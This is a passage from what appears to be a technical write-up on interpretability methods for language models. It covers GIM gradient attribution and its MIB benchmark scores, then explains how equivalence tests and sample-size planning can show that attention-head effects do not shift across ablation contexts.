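The GIM method changes the backward pass in three ways. It flattens the attention weights, so that positions with different values enter the sum. It treats the scale in layer normalisation as fixed. It also halves the gradient where two inputs that depend on the same component are multiplied together, because that component would otherwise be counted twice. On the MIB benchmark, GIM averaged 2.13 across tasks, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method with a score on every task and 0.93 for the standard gradient method. Higher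 scores are better, and a score above 1 means that circuits tend to outperform the full model, which can happen when they leave out harmful parts. For IOI in GPT-2 small, patching every connection directly scored slightly higher than GIM (2.30 compared with 2.24). On a second measure, which ignores the direction of effects, GIM scored about the same as the best earlier method.

GIM corrects for interaction among positions within a head, but it does not estimate a head's effect once another head is ablated. It also holds the normalisation fixed, which by design removes one real source of context shift. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes every change affects all the interacting attention scores together, which will not always be true. GIM is probably best used here to shortlist heads for the four-run test. A researcher could compute the gradients in the intact model and again with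 a set of heads ablated, then run the test on the heads whose scores changed most.

### Showing that no important shift exists

Failing to find a shift is weak evidence that there is none. With 200 prompts and a standard deviation of 1.4, an estimate of 0.05 has a 95% interval from −0.14 to 0.24. The interval includes zero, but also shifts almost half as large as b's original effect of 0.5.

A convincing negative result requires choosing in advance the smallest shift that would matter. If a forecast has to be right to within 0.1, the whole 90% confidence interval for the shift should lie between −0.1 and 0.1, which is the usual form of an equivalence test with a 5% error rate. This test needs far more data than detecting a large shift does. With a standard deviation of 1.4, about 530 prompts would narrow the interval to ±0.1 around the estimate, so the test would pass only if the estimate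 were exactly zero. A 90% chance of passing when the true shift is zero requires about 2,100 prompts.

By this standard, a shift can be statistically clear but too small to matter. The smallest interaction among Vaidvanathan and colleagues' 36 pairs was −0.004, with an interval that excluded zero, but no plausible use of these measurements depends on a difference of that size. Small shifts can add up, though. If the effects of 26 heads each shifted by 0.1 in the same direction, forecasts for the whole group could be wrong by 2.6, so claims about a group should be tested on the whole group.

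For a whole set of heads, the evidence against an important shift would be a cross-context correlation close to its ceiling, no reliable sign changes, and an interval within the chosen limits for every head. Few prompts should show large shifts, since an average near zero can hide large shifts in opposite directions. These results would have to hold on new prompts and with a second replacement value, and they would apply only to the two contexts tested. For example, a head can have the same effect in the intact model and in a 26-head circuit but a different effect at 60 heads, if a backup that masks it works at one of those sizes but not the other.
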